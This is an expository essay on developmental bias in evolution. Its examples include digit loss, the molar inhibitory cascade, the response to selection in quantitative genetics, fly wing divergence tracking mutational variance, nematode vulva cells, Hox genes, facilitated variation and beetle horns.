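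The answer probably involves Sonic hedgehog, a signalling protein that cells at the rear of the limb bud release. It first helps to give each digit its identity and then, for much longer, keeps cells dividing so that the bud widens. Skinks with fewer toes produce it for a shorter time, and fewer of their cells divide. This leaves less tissue to make toes from, but the toes that do form can develop fully.

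Mammals give a reason not to apply the rule to all limbs. *From limbs to leaves* discusses mammals that lost digits independently and attributes the variation to changes in both the early layout of the limb and later processes. Galis, van Alphen and Metz, in *Why Five Fingers?*, likewise emphasise that digits can start to form and then shrink away. Such a digit need not have been the last to appear. In a reply that seems right for amphibians, Nuño de la Rosa and Müller argue that Alberch and Gale were explaining *which* toes amphibians lose, and that their account would still hold if the last toe began to form and then stopped growing for lack of dividing cells.

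### The inhibitory cascade in molars

Molars also form in sequence, from front to back. In *Evolution of murine dentitions along the path of least developmental resistance*, Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall reported a rule, which biologists call the inhibitory cascade, for the relative sizes of molars in mice. The full study appeared in 2007.

The rule came from experiments in which researchers grew the lower molar buds of mice outside the body. According to *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms*, the back molars developed late in culture, but they returned to their normal growth rate if they were cut away from the front tooth early enough, so the front tooth must have been inhibiting them. In the model, each new molar's growth depends on the balance between inhibition from the molar in front and activation from the surrounding tissue.

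If the first molar has a size of 1, the size of the *n*-th is

1 + [(a − i)/i](n − 1),

where a is the strength of activation and i the strength of inhibition. Each molar differs from the one in front by the same amount, (a − i)/i. If a/i is 0.8, that amount is −0.2, and the three molars have sizes of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. They add up to 2.4, so the second molar is exactly one third of the total. If a/i is 1.2, the sizes are 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and the second is again one third. This holds whenever the formula gives three molars. Writing r for a/i, the sizes are 1, r and 2r − 1, which add up to 3r.

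*Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage* turns this into a testable prediction. If the sizes of the second and third molars are each divided by the size of the first, and the third-molar ratio is plotted against the second-molar ratio, the points should fall on a line with a slope of 2 and an intercept of −1. Most possible combinations of the two ratios lie off this line. A mutation that changes only the balance of activation and inhibition can make the molars smaller or larger toward the back, but it cannot produce a small molar between two large ones.

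When r falls to 0.5, the third molar's size reaches zero, so a gradual change in signalling removes a whole tooth, again the last to form. *The evolution of anthropoid molar proportions* notes that mammals lose teeth more often than they gain them, and that within a group of teeth they almost always lose the last to develop first.

Kavanagh and colleagues then looked at other murine rodents, the group that includes Old World rats and mice. These species eat different foods and have different molar proportions, and the rule predicted the range of proportions among them. The team concluded that ecology had driven evolution along "the path of least developmental resistance". On this view, a species' diet influences where it lies on the line set by development. Polly (2007), in *Development with a bite*, called the result "a remarkable connection" between developmental and evolutionary biology.

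The test was good because the rule came from experiments on a single species and was then used to predict the teeth of other species. But the test could not show that development never produces molars off the line, since selection might also favour an even gradient of sizes for chewing.

Variation within a species bears more directly on that question, and the model has done worse there. Vitek, Roseman and Bloch (2020), in *Mammal Molar Size Ratios and the Inhibitory Cascade at the Intraspecific Scale*, write that it explains patterns within a developing tooth row and between species but had so far failed to explain differences among individuals. This gap is serious because selection acts on those differences. The samples may be part of the problem, since few species had been tested and Vitek and colleagues, who examined the cotton mouse, say it was unclear what kind of sample would be adequate.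 The question remains open for primates, where a 2023 paper, *Rules of teeth development align microevolution with macroevolution in extant and extinct primates*, defends the link between variation within species and differences between them.

Some mammals, including many bears and some bats, depart from the rule. In those bears the second lower molar is the largest of the three, which no value of a/i allows. The rule describes which changes are easy under one way of making teeth, which can itself evolve.

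### Thresholds and feedback

The number of cells in a limb bud can change by one cell at a time, but a foot has either four toes or five, with nothing in between. There must be a threshold at which a small difference in cell number adds or removes a whole toe. Such thresholds can make some variants common and others absent, even if the underlying mutations are not biased toward any of them.

A crude model with made-up numbers shows how random mutation can produce patterned variation. Each toe needs 100 cells, a limb bud makes only whole toes, and the usual bud has 540 cells, enough for five. Mutations raise or lower that number by up to 60, with every value in the range equally likely, so buds have between 480 and 600 cells. One sixth of them have fewer than 500 and make four toes, and virtually all the rest make five. A related species looks the same, but its usual bud has 510 cells. The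 same mutations leave five twelfths of its buds with four toes, so it produces four-toed offspring two and a half times as often as the first species.

Alberch drew a more general version of this idea in a diagram that Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reproduce. Its axes are two quantities that control development, such as a rate of cell division and a rate of diffusion, and lines divide the space into regions, each corresponding to one form. Within a large region, many combinations give the same form, so most mutations have no visible effect. Near a line, a slight change can produce the form of the neighboring region. (RNA molecules have a comparable bias, since far more sequences fold into some shapes than into others.) A form that is common among variants of one species can be practically absent among variants of another because the species occupy different places in the diagram.

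The number of toes or teeth changes in whole steps, even when the underlying cause varies by degree. In cats, several mutations that affect the Sonic hedgehog pathway keep cells dividing where the last digits form, and the kittens have extra toes, mostly on the thumb side. *Regulation of tooth number by fine-tuning levels of receptor-tyrosine kinase signaling* (2011) reports on mice with mutations in genes for signalling antagonists, molecules that weaken a signal. Changing the dose of an antagonist could produce changes in tooth number like those in mammalian evolution. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, however, contrast digits with malformations of the head, which vary continuously.

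Feedback explains how an embryo can turn many small influences into one outcome. Zhu and Tabin describe the loop that controls growth in the limb bud:

- Cells along the bud's outer rim release Fgf proteins, which keep Sonic hedgehog switched on at the rear of the bud.
- Sonic hedgehog makes nearby cells produce a protein called Gremlin.
- Gremlin blocks another signal, Bmp, which would otherwise shut down Fgf. Fgf therefore continues, and so does Sonic hedgehog.

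The loop keeps the bud growing until the growth itself shuts the loop down. Cells that have made Sonic hedgehog cannot make Gremlin, and neither can their descendants. As these cells multiply, they form a widening gap between the source of Sonic hedgehog and the cells that can still respond to it. Once the gap is too wide, Gremlin production stops, Bmp shuts down Fgf, and Sonic hedgehog turns off. Fgf also suppresses Gremlin directly once its level is high enough.

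A mutation in any part of this loop can lengthen or shorten the same period of growth, so changes in unrelated genes can all add or remove tissue at the same place. Nobody knows yet which part differs among the *Hemiergis* skinks. An unpublished comparison that Zhu and Tabin cite found no differences between populations in the stretch of DNA that switches Sonic hedgehog on in limbs, so the cause may be elsewhere in the loop.

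### Variants that never arise and variants that die

To tell a variational constraint from a selective one, a researcher has to disturb development, examine the results early, and count the deaths.

Deaths among the treated axolotls cannot have created the pattern of toe loss in Alberch and Gale's experiment, although they could have hidden a few exceptions. Of every 100 treated animals, at least 90 survived, and about 30 of those lost a toe, always the fifth. Even if 10 died and all of them had lost a different toe, the fifth would still account for about three quarters of the cases. The larger uncertainty is whether colchicine is a fair substitute for mutation. Colchicine reduces the number of cells, and a mutation that affected the foot in some other way might remove a different toe.

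Some authors, as Salazar-Ciudad notes, reserve "constraint" for variation that development cannot produce and use "bias" for variation that it produces less often. Constraint in this sense is much harder to show, because an experiment can only set an upper limit on how often a variant arises. If a variant makes up a proportion p of all cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With none in 100 cases, p could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. That rate would be negligible in a laboratory but could be enough for evolution in a large population over thousands of generations. Researchers therefore need to understand the developmental mechanism, as well as count cases, before claiming that a variant is impossible.

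Alberch saw malformations as a way to separate the effects of development from those of selection. Severely malformed animals rarely survive in the wild, so selection cannot have favoured their shapes, yet the same shapes keep appearing. Two-headed animals turn up in various vertebrate groups, while three-headed ones are extremely rare. Conjoined twins come in the same three basic types in humans and in *Fundulus*, a small fish. Selection against these animals cannot explain why they take so few forms, unless the missing types die before anyone sees them. But development must be repeatedly producing any malformation that does recur.

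Extra digits are probably variants that development produces but selection removes. Cats and humans are sometimes born with them, yet hardly any living species normally has more than five digits on a limb. Galis and colleagues attribute this to pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits. Mutations that add a digit tend to disturb other parts of the embryo, so selection removes them even if the digit itself does no harm. If this is correct, extra digits should become less common from early embryos to newborns to adults, whereas a variant that development never produces would be absent at every stage.

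The two kinds of constraint can therefore apply to the same foot. Selection against side effects may keep the number of toes from rising above five, while the order in which toes develop biases which one disappears when the number falls. Biologists can test such explanations with breeding experiments, as they have with fly wings and butterfly eyespots. If breeders select for a missing form and the population evolves toward it, development was able to produce that form all along.

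## Whether developmental bias steers evolution

Breeding experiments can show whether development is able to produce a form and how much a bias hinders or helps. The second is shown by how fast a population responds to selection. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that depend on many genes, has an equation that predicts this response.

### The response to selection

The geneticist Russell Lande published the equation in 1979:

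Δz = Gβ.

Δz is the change in the average value of each trait over one generation. β, the selection gradient, is the strength of selection on each trait considered by itself. G is a matrix, or table of numbers, that describes the heritable variation in the population. It contains a variance for each trait, which measures how much individuals differ. It also contains a covariance for each pair of traits, which is positive if individuals with genes for a high value of one trait tend to have genes for a high value of the other.

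Suppose that two traits, such as the lengths of the front and hind legs, each have a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. The equation becomes

Δz₁ = β₁ + 0.8β₂

Δz₂ = 0.8β₁ + β₂.

If selection favours increasing both traits equally, β is (1, 1) and both traits increase by 1.8. If it favours longer front legs and shorter hind legs, β is (1, −1) and the traits change by only 0.2 and −0.2. With no covariance, each trait would change by 1 in either case. The same bias speeds up evolution in one direction and slows it in another. The second change would be impossible only if the covariance were exactly 1.

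Covariance also changes traits that selection does not act on. Selection on the front legs alone, with β = (1, 0), lengthens the hind legs by 0.8. If the hind legs must stay the same length, selection has to push them the other way with a strength of 0.8, and the front legs then change by only 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Biologists call this figure conditional evolvability. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, warn that measuring one trait at a time often overestimates how fast that trait can evolve, because selection may be pushing related traits the other way.

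A bias of this kind does not help on average. Suppose that both traits have to move by 1.8 units and that selection is equally strong in every case. With the covariance, the population needs one generation if the traits have to change together and nine if they have to change in opposite directions. Without the covariance, it needs 1.8 generations either way. If both kinds of change are equally common, the biased population takes five generations on average, almost three times as long. It is faster on average only if the traits have to change together in more than nine cases out of ten. This matters for the strong claim because whether a constraint helps depends on how often selection favours the changes that development readily produces.

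In 1996 the biologist Dolph Schluter called the direction with the most heritable variation the "genetic line of least resistance". In the example, it is the line along which both pairs of legs lengthen or shorten together. Schluter found that threespine sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly moved from the sea into lakes, had evolved closer to this line than chance would predict. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (Stansfield and Parsons, 2024) reports that the match held for at least 4 million years, as far back as the data went. It also cites counterexamples, and an estimate that evolution is three to four times slower when selection does not favour the line. Schluter expected selection to overcome the bias eventually.

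G reflects past selection and chance as well as developmental bias, because all three affect which variants a population contains. Two other matrices isolate developmental bias better. M describes the variation that new mutations add in each generation. Researchers estimate it by breeding many separate lines from one stock, using so few parents in each generation that selection can remove very little, and measuring how the lines come to differ. D describes developmental noise. An insect's left and right wings have the same genes and grow in nearly the same conditions, so differences between them come mostly from random events during development. If these events shift some veins more than others, development is biased even without genetic differences.

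### Butterfly eyespots

The wings of the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* have a row of eyespots, each with rings of different colours. The eyespots all form in the same way. Cells at the centre of a future eyespot release a signal, and the surrounding cells make pigment according to how much of it reaches them. Butterflies with one large eyespot usually have other large ones, so enlarging one while shrinking another ought to be difficult.

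Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution*, tested whether development constrains the evolution of two eyespots on a butterfly's forewing. They selected some lines for two large or two small eyespots, and others for one large and one small. Eyespot size evolved in every direction, including those that made the two eyespots differ. They concluded that natural selection, rather than internal constraint, was the main influence on eyespot sizes among living species.

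In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (2008), Allen, Beldade and colleagues repeated the test with colour composition, the share of an eyespot that each ring takes up. Lines selected for the same change in both eyespots responded quickly, but selection for opposite changes did not separate the two eyespots at all.

The difference probably comes from where each trait arises in development. The size of an eyespot depends on the signal from its own centre, so a mutation can affect one centre and leave the next one alone. The colours depend on how the wing tissue responds to the signal, and that response is the same all over the wing. In the starting population, size and colour had similar variances and were similarly correlated between eyespots, so applying the equation to G would not have predicted such different results.

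The failure to change colour does not prove that the change is impossible, but related butterflies suggest that the limit is real in some lineages and absent in others. Brattström and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, surveyed the wider group to which *Bicyclus* belongs. Eyespots on the same wing mostly shared their colour composition, except in the genus *Heteropsis*. There, different regions of the wing had come to respond differently to the same signal, and the colours of separate eyespots then diversified. For colour, development did affect which patterns evolved, until the developmental process itself changed.

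### Fly wings

Researchers can locate the points where wing veins meet on almost any fly, so they can use them to compare short-term variation with long-term evolution. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 of these points on each of more than 50,000 wings. They estimated M from mutation lines of *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly, and G from one wild population in Florida. A third matrix, R, described how fast species in the fruit fly's family had diverged over about 40 million years.

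They compared the matrices along the same set of directions, each a particular pattern of movement among the vein points. Species differed most in the directions in which mutation produced the most variation. On a logarithmic scale, mutational variance accounted for 92 per cent of the differences in divergence between directions. Divergence was nearly proportional to mutational variance.

Biologists would expect this if the supply of mutations limited evolution, but evolution was far too slow for that explanation. We can judge its speed by comparing it with how fast wings would diverge by chance if selection did not act on their shape. Mutation adds a variance of V_M in each generation, while drift removes variation. The two balance when a population of N breeding individuals has a genetic variance of about 2NV_M. In each generation, chance then moves the population's average by a random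 amount whose variance is the genetic variance divided by N, or about 2V_M. The population size cancels out, so the rate of divergence by chance depends only on mutation.

Fly wings diverged at less than a ten-thousandth of this rate. Houle and colleagues calculated that 187 generations of mutation produce as much variance as a million years of wing evolution, or ten million generations at their assumed ten a year. Wings are not difficult to change, since breeders have moved wing shape by several standard deviations in tens of generations. In a million years of evolution, an average wing trait moved by about 0.7 genetic standard deviations.

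Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to 185 million years. They collected wing shapes from 933 species, partly from drawings in the scientific literature, and compared 43 families in a large group that includes house flies, tsetse flies and fruit flies. Where a species had both a drawing and a photograph, the two gave almost the same shape. Across ten directions of wing shape, divergence between families correlated with mutational variance in *D. melanogaster* at r = 0.89 on a log scale. The correlation with D, which they estimated from left–right differences in the small fly *Sepsis punctum*, was 0.87. Divergence was about 10,000 times slower than drift predicts, even assuming one generation a year, and most of these flies have more.

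A shortage of variation alone cannot explain this result. If wings changed little in some directions only because mutations in those directions were scarce, the lineages should still have used all the variation that mutation supplied. They used about a ten-thousandth of it, even in the directions where mutation supplied the least. Stabilising selection, which removes individuals too far from the best form, most likely kept the wings similar.

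Stabilising selection does not easily explain the results either. If selection keeps every species close to its best wing shape, the differences between species should depend on where those best shapes are, and the amount of mutational variation should hardly matter. Houle and colleagues compared their results with standard models of evolution, and none predicted the combination of slow change, a near-proportional match with mutation and a strong resemblance between related species.

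### Why short-term variation predicts long-term change

The constraint explanation could still hold if nearly all the measured variation were useless to evolution. A mutation that improves a wing but weakens the fly would add to M without contributing to evolution. If 9,999 of every 10,000 units of variation had harmful side effects, the usable remainder would be small enough to limit evolution.

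Rohner and Berger looked for such side effects in 71 lines of *Sepsis punctum*. They raised the flies in small vials, where flight mattered little, and measured lifespan, speed of development, juvenile survival, body size and early reproduction. Some lines were healthier overall than others, but health was not related to wing shape. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment could have missed subtle effects. Another problem for the explanation is that the harmful mutations would have to follow the same pattern as the rare useful ones. On this view M reflects almost entirely harmful mutations, so it would not otherwise predict where the useful ones led. Houle and colleagues did find that holding all other measured aspects of the wing constant reduced the usable variation, but by a factor of about ten, not ten thousand.

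In *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024) used data on fossils and living species and found that traits with more heritable variation diverged more between populations and, less strongly, between species. They suggested a different role for constraint, in which each population evolves toward an optimum that keeps moving back and forth, and traits with little variation lag behind.

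For example, suppose that the optimum for two traits jumps by one unit and stays there for 10 generations before it jumps back. A trait with plenty of variation closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation, so it gets 89 per cent of the way to the new optimum. A trait with a tenth of the variation closes 2 per cent per generation and gets only 18 per cent of the way. Populations sampled at different times will differ much more in the first trait, though neither trait changes much in the long run. If the optimum stayed at its new value for 200 generations, the second trait would get 98 per cent of the way, and the difference between the traits would almost disappear.

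This explanation works well for the periods that Holstad and colleagues mostly studied, typically less than a million years, but it is less convincing for fly wings. Rohner and Berger object that, over much longer periods, drift and selection toward different optima should hide the effect of these fluctuations. Tracking an optimum that moves around a shared centre also would not by itself make closely related families more alike than distant ones, yet ancestry accounted for 86 per cent of the differences among families.

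Rohner and Berger prefer a third explanation, that selection shaped both the wings and the way they vary. Selection often favours a combination of traits rather than a high or low value of one trait. For example, a large wing may need different proportions from a small one. If the same combinations stay useful for millions of years, species will diverge mainly in ways that preserve them. Selection may also favour developmental systems in which mutations tend to change the traits together, because those mutations do less harm. Mutation and divergence would then follow the same pattern even though mutation never limited the speed of evolution.

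The direct evidence for this is modest. Among the 127 species whose wing size they knew, Rohner and Berger found that wing shape changes with size in a direction that also has unusually high developmental noise and divergence. But when they removed the effect of size, most of the match remained, with correlations of 0.82 for mutation and 0.79 for noise, so selection for the right proportions at each size is at best part of the explanation. Theorists also disagree about how easily selection can reshape the effects of mutations, a question that computer models have explored in detail.

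Saito, Tsuboi and Takahashi (2025), in *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships*, reached a similar conclusion from fruit flies alone. They compared six levels of variation, from differences between one fly's own wings to 40 million years of divergence, and found positive relationships throughout. Developmental noise best predicted long-term divergence, accounting for 85 per cent of the differences between directions. G accounted for only 58 per cent of the differences among living populations of one species, although theory links those two levels most closely. They argue that if noise caused divergence through a series of intermediate steps, the relationship should weaken along the way, so it is more likely that long-term evolution shaped development.

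This argument is suggestive, but differences in measurement quality could produce much of the same pattern. Saito and colleagues point out that they could estimate noise and long-term divergence most reliably, using thousands of wings for each, while the population comparison used 11 populations. Poor estimates would make a real relationship between G and recent divergence look weaker.

### Nematodes and dung beetles

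Comparing lineages whose biases differ is a good way to find out whether bias affects evolution. In nematode worms, the vulva (the opening through which eggs leave the body) develops from a row of six cells, numbered P3.p to P8.p from front to back. According to *A broad mutational target explains a fast rate of phenotypic evolution*, the middle cells P5.p, P6.p and P7.p divide several times to form the vulva, while P4.p and P8.p usually divide once and merge with the skin. In *Caenorhabditis*, the genus of the laboratory worm *C. elegans*, the fate of P3.p evolves much faster than the fates of the other five cells. P3.p sometimes divides like P4.p and sometimes merges with the skin without dividing.

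In *Evolution of developmental bias explains divergent patterns of phenotypic evolution* (2025), Picao-Osorio, Bouleau and colleagues compared *Caenorhabditis* with another group, *Oscheius*, whose fastest-evolving cell is P4.p. In each group, the fastest-evolving cell also varies most within species and is most sensitive to random mutations. They found that the difference in sensitivity to mutation was enough to explain which cell evolved fastest.

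They propose that the bias moved from one cell to another because the response to Wnt, a signalling protein, shifted. A slight change in the dose of Wnt makes little difference to a cell's fate when the dose is high or low, but it can switch the fate in a sensitive range in between, much like the threshold for losing a toe. If P3.p is in the sensitive range in one group and P4.p is in the other, the same kinds of mutation will mostly affect a different cell in each group.

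The worms are better evidence than fly wings that bias can influence evolution, because the groups of worms that differ in bias also differ in what evolved. But the comparison has only two groups, and selection could have favoured a different fate in each. Neither cell normally helps to form the vulva, though, so a change in either cell's fate may do the worm little harm. If so, the difference can be explained by mutation producing some changes more often and selection doing little to stop them. Other traits can be just as open to mutation without evolving. *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, an earlier study of mutation lines in these worms, points out that selection may remove the variants that mutation produces most readily.

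The result was different in the dung beetle *Onthophagus taurus*, a Mediterranean species that arrived in the southeastern United States by accident in the 1970s and spread north. Females dig breeding tunnels with broad, shovel-like front legs. Within 80 to 100 generations, the northern populations had evolved broader legs than the southern ones.

Rohner (2025), in *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation*, photographed the left and right front legs of 434 female beetles raised in the laboratory. He estimated D from the differences between the two sides and G from the differences between families. Directions of shape variation with more developmental noise also had more genetic variation, with a correlation of 0.87 across six directions. This matched the result in flies. But the change in leg shape from south to north was at an angle of 80 degrees to the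 main direction of noise, where 90 degrees would mean no relationship, and it did not follow G either. The way leg shape changes with temperature during growth was equally unrelated to the noise.

The beetles' developmental bias predicted their genetic variation but did not determine the direction in which they evolved. It could still have affected how fast they evolved, but Rohner could not test this because he had no measurements of selection from which to calculate how much the legs should have changed. He suggests that evolution might have bypassed the bias because beetles that grow up in the cold already develop broader legs, so the northern populations may only have strengthened an existing response.

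A simple constraint explanation does not easily fit both this result and the fly-wing result. A shortage of variation should matter most over a hundred generations, before the rarer mutations have had time to arise, and least over a hundred million years. Yet the beetles showed no match over the short period, while the flies showed a close match over the long one. Differences between the animals may partly explain the contrast. Rohner points out that fly wings form from special tissue that develops its adult form very rapidly in the pupa, whereas beetle legs form from cells that were already part of the larva's legs. Such rapid development may need tighter control, and so have a stronger bias.

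### The objection that selection prevails

Many population geneticists doubt that developmental bias matters much for adaptation. Almost every measured trait has some heritable variation, and selection can accumulate small changes for a very long time. In a survey that Pélabon and colleagues reproduce, the typical length measurement had enough heritable variation to double in 715 generations if selection on it were as strong as selection on fitness itself. Selection in nature is usually much weaker, but lineages have millions of generations. On this view, bias may delay an adaptation, but selection determines where the population ends up. The eyespot sizes, the beetles' legs and the breeding experiments on fly wings all support this view.

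One reply is that variation in every separate trait does not guarantee variation in every combination of traits. Two traits with a covariance of 0.99 both look highly variable, but selection for opposite changes in them would produce almost no response. Conditional evolvability can only stay the same or fall as researchers account for more related traits, and they rarely measure more than a few. The eyespot colours are a practical example, because the population had variation in the colours of each eyespot but could not evolve two eyespots with different colours.

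Another reply concerns useful forms that have yet to arise by mutation. Suppose one form arises once in 100 generations and gives its owner 1 per cent more offspring, while a better form arises once in 100,000 generations and gives its owner 5 per cent more. Most new variants die out by bad luck while they are rare. The chance that a beneficial one will take over the population is about twice its advantage, so 2 per cent for the first form and 10 per cent for the better one. The first form therefore takes over about once in 5,000 generations and the better form about once in a million, so the first is 200 times as likely to take over before the other does.

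*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found this effect in simulations of biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a small set of genes. Moderately fit shapes that mutation often produced could take over at the expense of fitter shapes that it rarely produced. How well this answers the population geneticists depends on the trait. If both forms are already in the population, the fitter one has the advantage however rarely it arose. Beetles always vary in leg width, so selection can begin at once. A new joint or a new arrangement of parts may have to wait for a particular mutation, so the order of arrival can matter a great deal. The fitter form may still replace the common one later, unless the population has meanwhile evolved something that makes the change harmful or much less likely.

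In *Developmental bias and evolution*, the biologist Tobias Uller argues against treating selection and development as rivals, because past selection builds regularities of the environment into development. If warm water is usually also acidic, for example, the genes that help an animal cope with heat and those that help it cope with acid may come to regulate one another. Random mutations will then tend to change both abilities together, so a population will adapt faster to warmer, more acidic water but will be worse off in warm water with unusually low acidity.

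Population geneticists could accept most of this, since selection remains the source of the useful bias. The remaining disagreement is about how the bias affects later evolution. Because it reflects past conditions, it helps only to the extent that new demands resemble old ones, and it can otherwise hinder the response to them. In the two-trait example, new demands had to resemble old ones more than nine times in ten for the bias to help. The fly wing data cannot show whether real lineages meet such a standard, because they record the directions in which the wings evolved but not all the directions that selection favoured along the way.

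## Conserved genes, modules and body plans

Fly wings and beetle legs have changed shape many times, but they have remained wings and legs. A new kind of part, or a new arrangement of parts, is a bigger change. Very different animals build their bodies with much the same genes. Several biologists have concluded that animals could become so different because these genes have changed so little, even though a shared developmental system might seem to restrict these bigger changes most.

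### Hox genes

In 1983, William McGinnis and Mike Levine, two researchers in Basel, used a short piece of DNA from a fruit fly gene as a probe to look for matching sequences in other animals, and found them in beetles, earthworms, frogs, mice and humans (McInerney, *Constraints Make Things*, July 2026). The matching sequence, called the homeobox, is 180 DNA letters long and occurs in the Hox genes, a family of genes that affect which body part develops where.

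Each Hox gene encodes a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and makes other genes more or less active. Different Hox genes are active in overlapping zones from the head of the embryo to its tail, so the cells in each region contain their own combination of Hox proteins. The combination determines which other genes become active there to form a leg, a wing or a rib. Gene duplication enlarged the set, so a mouse has 39 Hox genes while a fruit fly has eight. In both animals the order of the genes along the chromosome matches the order of their zones along the body.

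A mutation that changes where a Hox gene is active can therefore put a complete part in the wrong place. The geneticist William Bateson described such cases in 1894, long before anyone knew the cause. In one, a well-formed leg grows where an antenna should be.

Fruit flies have one pair of wings and, behind them, a pair of small balancing organs called halteres. The gene *Ultrabithorax* is active in the segment with the halteres, where its protein represses the genes that lay out a wing. If mutations remove its activity from that segment, the wing genes become active there as they are in the segment in front, and the fly grows a second pair of wings. The mutations only release a process that the fly already uses elsewhere, and contain no information about veins or bristles.

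The four-winged fly cannot fly. McInerney points out that the extra wings have no flight muscles, do not hinge properly and are not under nervous control. They also repeat an existing part, so they would not count as a novelty under Müller and Wagner's 1991 definition.

Evolution can also change which genes a Hox protein affects. In beetles, *Ultrabithorax* lets the wing genes run and blocks a different programme, although the gene is recognisably the same. *Gene regulatory networks* (2026) makes the general point that a gene's function depends on the system around it. A conserved gene can have a new effect if its connections change, as with *Pax-6* and eyes.

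### Facilitated variation

In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (2007), the biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner build a broader theory on this idea. They propose that most new animal traits since the Cambrian (more than 500 million years ago, when most major animal groups first appear as fossils) have come from changes in regulation that make the same components work at new times, in new places or in new amounts.

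Gerhart and Kirschner use the term *conserved core processes* for components such as the machinery for reading genes, moving cells and sending signals between cells. By their figures, 79 per cent of mouse genes have recognisable relatives outside the chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, and 23 per cent have relatives in bacteria and other cells without a nucleus. Humans have only about four or five times as many genes as the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Gerhart and Kirschner explain this small difference by the many ways components can be combined. The arithmetic supports this, since just 20 components can form more than a million different subsets.

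Most changes to the working parts of these genes are lethal, so evolution can hardly alter a large share of the genome. They acknowledge that this makes it puzzling that animals vary so much. Their answer is that the core processes have properties that make them easy to use in new ways.

One such property is *weak regulatory linkage*, in which a simple signal triggers a complicated response that is already built in. In an early vertebrate embryo, for example, certain cells can form nervous tissue without detailed instructions, but they send one another a signal that prevents it. A nearby group of cells, the organiser, releases molecules that block this signal without binding to the responding cells, and nervous tissue develops. Evolution can therefore move or replace the trigger without changing the response. This seems to have happened with sex determination. Temperature triggers male or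 female development in some fish and reptiles, and chromosomes trigger it in others, through similar underlying mechanisms.

*Exploratory processes* generate many possibilities and keep a few. Microtubules, protein fibres that help organise a cell, grow in random directions and shrink back unless something at the cell's edge stabilises them. If a mutation moves the stabilising molecules, the fibres accumulate in the new place without any change to the fibres themselves.

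Finally, the embryo has *compartments*. Midway through development, it consists of a grid of regions, about 100 in an insect and perhaps 200 in a vertebrate, each with one or a few distinctive regulatory genes active. The Hox genes help to define these regions. A fruit fly has one process for making appendages, which produces a leg in the thorax and biting mouthparts in the head because different regulatory genes modify it. Compartments make the body modular, meaning that its parts can change with little effect on one another. They reduce pleiotropy, since a mutation can alter how one region uses a gene and leave the gene's other uses alone. (How modularity evolves is a separate problem, and one that researchers have studied with computer models.)

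### How a limb adjusts to a longer bone

Mutations that lengthened a forelimb bone must have occurred many times in the evolution of the bat's wing. A longer bone is useless unless muscles, nerves and blood vessels fit it.

At first, the limb bud contains only the cells that will form bone and the deeper layer of the skin. Muscle precursors then migrate in from the trunk and settle where signals from the developing bone and skin direct them, so the muscles fit the bone at its new length. Next, far more nerve fibres than the limb needs grow in from the spinal cord. Those that happen to touch a muscle receive a protein that stabilises them, and the rest shrink back. Last, cells that are short of oxygen release a signal that makes nearby blood vessels grow toward them, so any extra tissue gets a blood supply. Without this response, the limit on how far oxygen can diffuse would be a serious problem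 for the extra tissue.

One mutation has thus led to coordinated changes in four tissues. If each tissue needed its own matching mutation, and each mutation arose in one birth in 10,000, all four would occur together in one birth in 10¹⁶. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because selection could lengthen the bone a little, then adjust the muscles a little, and repeat. Gerhart and Kirschner claim that development makes most of these alternating adjustments unnecessary, so organisms can survive larger changes and evolution needs fewer steps.

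Direct evidence shows that tissues adjust in this way. Peterson and Müller mention a goat that was born without forelegs and learned to move on its hind legs, after which its skeleton and muscles changed too. Gerhart and Kirschner rely more on an experiment with beaks. One species of Galápagos finch has a large beak suited to cracking nuts, while another has a small, forceps-like beak. In embryos of the large-beaked species, the tissue that forms the beak produces the signalling protein Bmp earlier and in larger amounts. When researchers added Bmp to the same tissue in chick embryos, the chicks developed deep, broad beaks whose parts still fitted together and joined the head properly.

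The chick experiment is good evidence that a change in one signal can alter many parts in a coordinated way. A deeper beak is a change of proportion, so the experiment is not evidence about new structures. The four-winged fly also shows that accommodation can fail even when a part is well formed, since its extra wings did not acquire the muscles and nerves they needed.

Gerhart and Kirschner ask whether their theory is testable or "merely a post hoc rationalization". The theory predicts that biologists will keep finding old processes in new traits, and that a few regulatory changes made in the laboratory will produce large but viable changes in the body. The second prediction is a much better test, because biologists often start their searches with genes they already know and so would tend to find old genes even if new ones also mattered. The theory is also broad enough to be compatible with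 almost any regulatory change by any genetic route, and Gerhart and Kirschner allow that animals added important components after the Cambrian, including bone and skin proteins and the adaptive immune system.

### Beetle horns

Dung beetle horns are a better candidate for a novelty than beaks. They grow from the head or the thorax and do not obviously correspond to any structure in other insects. *When the end modifies its means* (Moczek, 2022) reports that the horns nevertheless depend on some of the same genes that lay out a leg from base to tip. Those genes also help pattern the mouse's tail and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives.

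Finding the same genes active in horns and legs would not prove that horns need them. Researchers can test this with RNA interference, which destroys a gene's messenger RNA before cells can use it to make protein. In 2009, Moczek and Debra Rose used it on beetle larvae to reduce the activity of three leg-patterning genes. Reducing *Distal-less* or *homothorax* altered the horns, but reducing *dachshund* affected the legs and not the horns. The effects on horns also differed between species, sexes and parts of the body.

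Beetle horn development uses some leg genes and not others, and different species use them differently. The four-winged fly, by contrast, switches on the whole wing programme in a new place. Partial reuse is more convincing as a source of novelty, because a horn is not a misplaced leg. Whether horns are entirely new depends partly on what counts as new. Moczek notes that the gene networks behind two structures can share ancestry even when the structures themselves do not.

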